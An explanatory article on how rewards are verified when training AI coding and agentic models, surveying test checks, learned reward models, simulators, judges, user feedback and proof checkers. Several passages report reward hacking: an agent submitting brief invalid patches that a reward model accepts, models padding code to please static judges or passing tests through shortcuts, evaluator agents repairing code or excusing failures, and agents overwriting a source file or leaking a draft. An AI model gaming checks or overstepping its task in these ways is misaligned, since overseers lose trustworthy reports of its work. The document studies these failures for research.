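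Developers often grade such work with a final-state check, a script that inspects the files or database after the agent stops. Suppose the script opens the agent's summary and looks for the text "120 million". The table adds four invented attempts to those in the example.

| What the agent did | Check | Was the work right? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 100 million US dollars | Rejects | No |
| Reported 120 million US dollars | Accepts | No, wrong currency |
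| Reported 120 million euros | Accepts | Yes |
| Reported 0.12 billion euros | Rejects | Yes |
| Reported 120 million euros and overwrote the final report | Accepts | No, it destroyed the source |
| Reported 120 million euros and emailed the draft to a client | Accepts | No, it leaked a document |

A better script could convert units, check the currency, compare the source files with a backup and scan the outgoing mail, but someone has to anticipate each problem first. A full report also contains dozens of figures and interpretations, and someone has to work out the right answer for each. Even then, the script couldn't check whether the report was clear or useful.

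### Three criteria for a reward

*The Verification Horizon* judges rewards by their scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A verifier is scalable if it uses few enough resources to run throughout training, and faithful to the extent that its verdicts reflect the user's intent. It is robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual work and on work by a model whose training has encouraged it to exploit the verifier.

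According to the Qwen team, most reward methods meet only two of three requirements: low cost, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to cheating. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges are cheap and can assess more, but a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive. The team overstates the robustness of tests, since its own model often passed them through shortcuts.

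Researchers have tried many substitutes for running a test suite.

| Verifier | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for code | A problem and a program | A score |
| Learned simulator | A patch, the tests and the reference patch | A predicted test report |
| Patch comparison | Two patches for one task | The share of lines they have in common |
| Measured objective | Several programs and a scoring program | A ranking |
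| Rubric or interactive judge | A web page and a checklist | A score |
| User feedback | A conversation with a user | Approval or rejection of each step |
| Agent evaluator | A specification and a finished project | A report and a score |
| Evidence-based checking | Several attempts and the source files | A revised result and a record of checks |
| Proof checker | A program, a formal specification and a proof | Acceptance or rejection |

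### Reading code without running it

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores programs without running them. They first ran ordinary test-based reinforcement learning on about 24,000 contest problems and saved the programs generated during training. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They also added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem, so that the reward model would account for relevance.

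The reward model learns to give the better program, c⁺, a higher score than the worse one, c⁻. It turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

$$P(c^+ \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}$$

A two-point lead, for example, means 88% confidence. During reinforcement learning, the software gives a reward of zero to any reply without a single block of code that parses. It converts the score z of any other program to ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so these programs always receive a higher reward than code that fails to parse.

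Zhu and colleagues used this reward to train two Qwen models on the same contest problems and averaged their scores over four benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Running the tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| A general reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCoder's reward model for code | 33.2% | 38.2% |
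| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

CodeScaler did better than the tests it had learned from, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its graded scores. If all eight programs in a group fail, all-or-nothing tests provide nothing to learn from, but a graded score can still rate the best of them highest.

The paper also reports a gain of 14.6 points for the smaller model when trained on 44,000 problems "without requiring any test cases". The original 24,000 problems alone produced a gain of 13.6 points, so adding problems without tests contributed only 1 point more. The reward model had also learned from the original problems' tests. CodeScaler can therefore extend the use of good tests to new problems, but it still needs those tests to learn from.

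A reward model also has to stay accurate as the programs it scores get better. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) asked models to find the one correct program in lists of two to five without running any. Random guessing succeeds 32% of the time. The table shows results for verifiers trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before choosing.

| The wrong programs in the list | 1.5-billion-parameter verifier | 14-billion-parameter verifier |
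|---|---|---|
| Pass less than half of the tests | 49.6% | 88.0% |
| The same, but by stronger models | 46.1% | 83.7% |
| Pass less than half, with edits meant to mislead | 41.0% | 83.7% |
| Pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 40.7% | 66.8% |

The larger verifier did well with stronger programmers and misleading edits, but much worse when the wrong programs were nearly right. A model in training is likely to write more such programs as it improves, so the reward may become less reliable. Long reasoning helped considerably. A 14-billion-parameter verifier that reasoned only briefly found the correct program in 44.2% of the hardest lists, but took about a quarter as much compute to train. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured how well the verifiers chose and ranked programs, but did not use them as rewards in training.

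### Simulating the test run

SWE-World, by Sun and colleagues, aims to reduce the resources needed to build environments. An agent can still read and edit real files, but when it tries to run the project, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits a patch, a second model predicts the test report and whether the patch passes. Both models learned from recorded runs in real environments.

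Simulated output was useful, but worse than real output. One agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with real execution and 60.2% with the best simulator. The larger of two reward models gave the same final verdict as the real tests 77.0% of the time.

The smaller one, which Sun and colleagues used in their main reinforcement learning run, was 75.4% accurate. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 77% of correct patches and 27% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, was about 0.5. That is enough for learning if the errors are random. The trained agent improved from 52.0% to 55.0%.

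Another run used a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. In a separate comparison on a small training set, leaving out the reasoning lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 57.8%.

SWE-World still needs tests, because its reward model reads the task's tests and the reference patch, neither of which the agent sees. The method let the team use 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any environments. But without building a project, nobody can confirm that its tests fail before the fix and pass after it.

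### Comparing patches

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, use neither tests nor a reference patch written by developers. They give a strong "teacher" model a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction about a type of bug. The teacher makes a change and writes a description of it. It then starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The check measures how much of the first patch, P₁, reappears in the second, P₂:

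$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second includes six of them, r is 0.6. This score is weak evidence of whether either patch is correct, because two identical wrong patches score 1 and two correct patches may share no lines.

Shen and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the teacher's attempts. They compared attempts chosen at several levels of r, from no overlap to a complete match, using up to 7,400 examples. The level of r made no clear difference to the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 49.5%. They estimate that reaching the same performance with reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much.

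This seems to conflict with CodeMidas, where 1,000 checked tasks did slightly better than 8,000 unchecked ones. The training method probably explains the difference. A model that imitates a capable teacher can learn how to search a project and edit files even from an attempt that ends in a bad patch. In reinforcement learning, the verdict determines which of its own attempts the model learns to repeat. SERA therefore provides little evidence that a developer can do without a verifier in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward once no stronger teacher exists.

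### Measured scores without a known best answer

Some tasks have no known best answer, but software can measure which of two answers is better. For example, if a program plans a delivery route, software can easily check that the route visits every address and add up its length, even if nobody knows the shortest route.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12 contest tasks of this kind. Their method, RiVER, runs all the programs in a group on the same hidden cases and ranks them separately on each case, so that cases with large numbers don't dominate the reward. Suppose program X finds routes of 9,000, 60 and 55 km on three maps, and program Y finds routes of 9,100, 40 and 45 km. X has the shorter average, but Y is better on two of the three maps and only about 1% worse on the other.

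RiVER also gives the best program in each group a much larger reward than the rest. Suppose one of eight programs gets a reward of 1, five near-copies of an ordinary method get 0.8 each, and two invalid programs get 0. The mean is 0.625, so before any scaling the best program has an advantage of +0.375 and each copy has +0.175. The five copies total +0.875, so training promotes the ordinary method more strongly than the best one. If the copies got only 0.3 each, the best program would have an advantage of about +0.69 and each copy about −0.01.

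The two models trained this way improved their rank on a benchmark of similar contests by about 9%. They also gained 2.4 and 3.5 points on average on ordinary programming benchmarks with exact answers, although none of the training tasks had such answers. Training on the raw scores improved results on the optimisation contests, but not consistently on the exact-answer problems.

RiVER needs no reference solution, but it needs a program that measures the right thing. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) needs more, because it ranks each new program against existing solutions, with a median of 66 per problem. Neither method would help with the revenue report, since nobody has a formula for its quality.

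### Judging web pages

For web pages, the Qwen team in *The Verification Horizon* began with a static judge that reads the code, looks at screenshots and works through a checklist. The checklist averages 26 items and covers areas such as function, layout and appearance. The team tested the judge on pages that eight models built for 671 tasks. It ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons between pages.

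The second result matters more for GRPO, which ranks one model's attempts at the same task. Errors on individual pages can cancel out when averaged over hundreds of tasks, but during training each error still affects a weight update. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since people and judges can easily differ on whether two similar pages are equally good.

A static judge also can't check whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address, so the team's interactive judge uses the page. A model plans all the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes in advance, a real browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording. Planning everything at once takes less compute than deciding after each click, but the judge can't change its plan if something unexpected happens.

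In reinforcement learning, static judges led the model to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team also had a model produce four pages per task and trained it on the ones the interactive judge preferred. Its score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, although part of that gain could come from the extra training. The team says judges still do poorly at assessing qualities people notice at once, such as whether an animation feels smooth.

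### Users as judges

Users know what they wanted, but they rarely score the result. The Qwen team collected about 125,500 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and used a model to infer from each reply whether the user approved of the previous step. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, as satisfied users mostly just moved on to the next request.

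Discarding the steps that users had rejected was a mistake. When the team trained a model to imitate the conversations without those steps, its average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Including them at 80% of normal weight raised the average to 44.4%, so much of what an assistant does in a rejected step is apparently still worth learning.

The best method, Span-KTO, made approved steps more likely and rejected ones less likely, while still imitating the neutral ones. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for plain imitation.

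These rewards can be wrong, because a user may reject correct work or accept code with a fault that appears later, and the model that interprets the reply can misread it. The data came from professional engineers at one company, whose replies may be more precise than other users'. The training used recorded conversations, so it doesn't show how well a model would learn from live feedback on its own new behaviour.

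### An agent that tests a whole project

When an agent builds an entire project from a description, different designs need different tests. The Qwen team had an evaluator agent turn the description into a checklist, examine the finished project, write and run its own tests, and give a score. To check the evaluator, the team compared its scores with the results of hidden test suites for 104 projects.

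Early versions of the evaluator often judged the code by reading it. Others tested single functions and missed that the project wouldn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. As the team changed the instructions to prevent these faults, the share of projects on which the evaluator picked the best of up to four attempts rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The share fell to 59.6% with a more detailed fifth version. These differences could partly be chance, since there were only about 100 projects, but adding rules didn't guarantee better judgement.

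The strongest evaluator, which used Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time, but the attempts it rated as good enough to pass averaged 61.5% on the hidden tests. This gap is large, though some of those tests may check details that the description leaves out.

The team then used an evaluator to choose examples for a smaller model to imitate.

| Training examples | Final score |
|---|---|
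| None (before training) | 11.4% |
| 9,139 chosen at random | 21.6% |
| 9,139 chosen by the evaluator | 23.5% |
| All 19,050 | 24.8% |

The evaluator chose examples better than chance, but keeping every example worked best. The evaluator's main benefit was saving training time. This experiment doesn't test the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model could learn to exploit the evaluator's blind spots.

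### Checking claims against evidence

*VeriHarness* deals with work such as the revenue report, for which no test exists and no stronger model is available as a judge. The same model makes ten attempts at each task and checks them against the source files. One investigator looks at claims on which the attempts disagree. In the example, it finds from the version history that the final report replaces the draft, which settles the choice between 100 and 120 million. Another investigator looks for errors in claims that all the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros. The model then picks the best attempt and corrects it.

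Agreement between attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On one set of professional tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time, so voting would miss many correct values that the model had found.

Across five benchmarks, the full method raised average scores by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. The source files provide outside feedback, so this result is consistent with the finding that models struggle to correct themselves without it. Choosing an attempt without revising it helped much more when the attempts disagreed (6.1 points) than when they all gave the same answer (0.6 points). In about 70% of the shared errors that the second investigator missed,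 it had checked a correct step that came before the mistake.

The method has two drawbacks as a source of rewards. Producing about 26,000 attempts for the study cost more than $100,000, or nearly $4 each, and every task needs ten. The method also doesn't produce the score for each attempt that GRPO requires. Zhang, Han and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the method's records of checked claims into a reward.

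### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. It is a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. To use one on code, somebody has to write a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For the earlier task of adding up the odd elements in even positions, it could be:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i \text{ even},\ x_i \text{ odd}} x_i \quad \text{for every list } x$$

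The model then submits a program and a proof that it meets the specification. No valid proof exists for attempt B, which ignores oddness, or for a program that only stores the answers to three tests. The proof covers every possible list, so the model has no untested inputs to exploit.

A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If the specification's author counts positions from one instead of zero, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong program. If a specification for sorting says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a reward based on that specification would teach the model to return empty lists. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a clear report or an attractive web page. Proofs also don't solve the problem of uniform groups, since a model that never completes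 a proof earns zero on every attempt.

### Whether a fixed reward can keep working

The Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training, and argues that verifiers have to develop alongside models. Two findings support this: the model learned to exploit the static web judges, and reviewers in the team's work on shortcuts kept adding newly discovered tricks to a monitor.

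However, that experiment doesn't test the claim directly. It compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how well the original monitor would have worked without updates. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as specified. But a proof checker only has to check the proof that the model supplies. The theorem also implies nothing about what happens as a model improves.

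The claim doesn't hold in every case. A checker for exact maths answers or formal proofs doesn't become less accurate as the model improves. The model does stop learning from it once every task is solved, which the team counts as a failure of the reward, but adding new tasks fixes that without changing the checker. RiVER's ranking rule can also stay fixed, because it ranks each program against others by the same model, so the standard rises as the model improves.

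The claim is much more convincing for judges of reports, web pages and whole projects, which only approximate what people want. Updating such a judge takes a trusted way to find its mistakes. The Qwen team used hidden tests to improve its agent evaluator, and VeriHarness learned new checks from graders' feedback on practice tasks. CodeScaler and SWE-World also learned from real test results. These substitutes still need some trusted verdicts, though they make a limited supply go further.

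### A hard case: judging research proposals

Trusted verdicts are especially scarce for research ideas, whose value may take years to become clear. A developer who wanted to reward good proposals in training couldn't wait that long, so the reward would have to come from somebody's judgement. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic published *TASTE*, which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

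Suppose a model judges pairs of proposals and picks the better one 60% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. In theory, a model could still learn from these verdicts if the errors were random. But a judge may consistently favour proposals that are longer or sound more confident, and a model trained on its verdicts would learn to write that way. People's verdicts are an imperfect reference too, since experts can disagree about which idea is better. The benchmarks *rTaste* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026) also examine judgement in research.

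### Whether the shortage has slowed progress

AI progress has sped up even though good rewards are scarce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the November results of the evaluator METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The original version of METR's plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

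METR had also studied Anthropic, a leading developer, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

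These results show that a shortage of tests has not stopped progress in coding. They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration but warns that it may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

Kinniment and colleagues included some of those tasks and found that models are improving on them too. Some of that improvement may carry over from training on checkable work, as it did in the RiVER and CodeMidas experiments. But models still do much worse on these tasks than in coding, where they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
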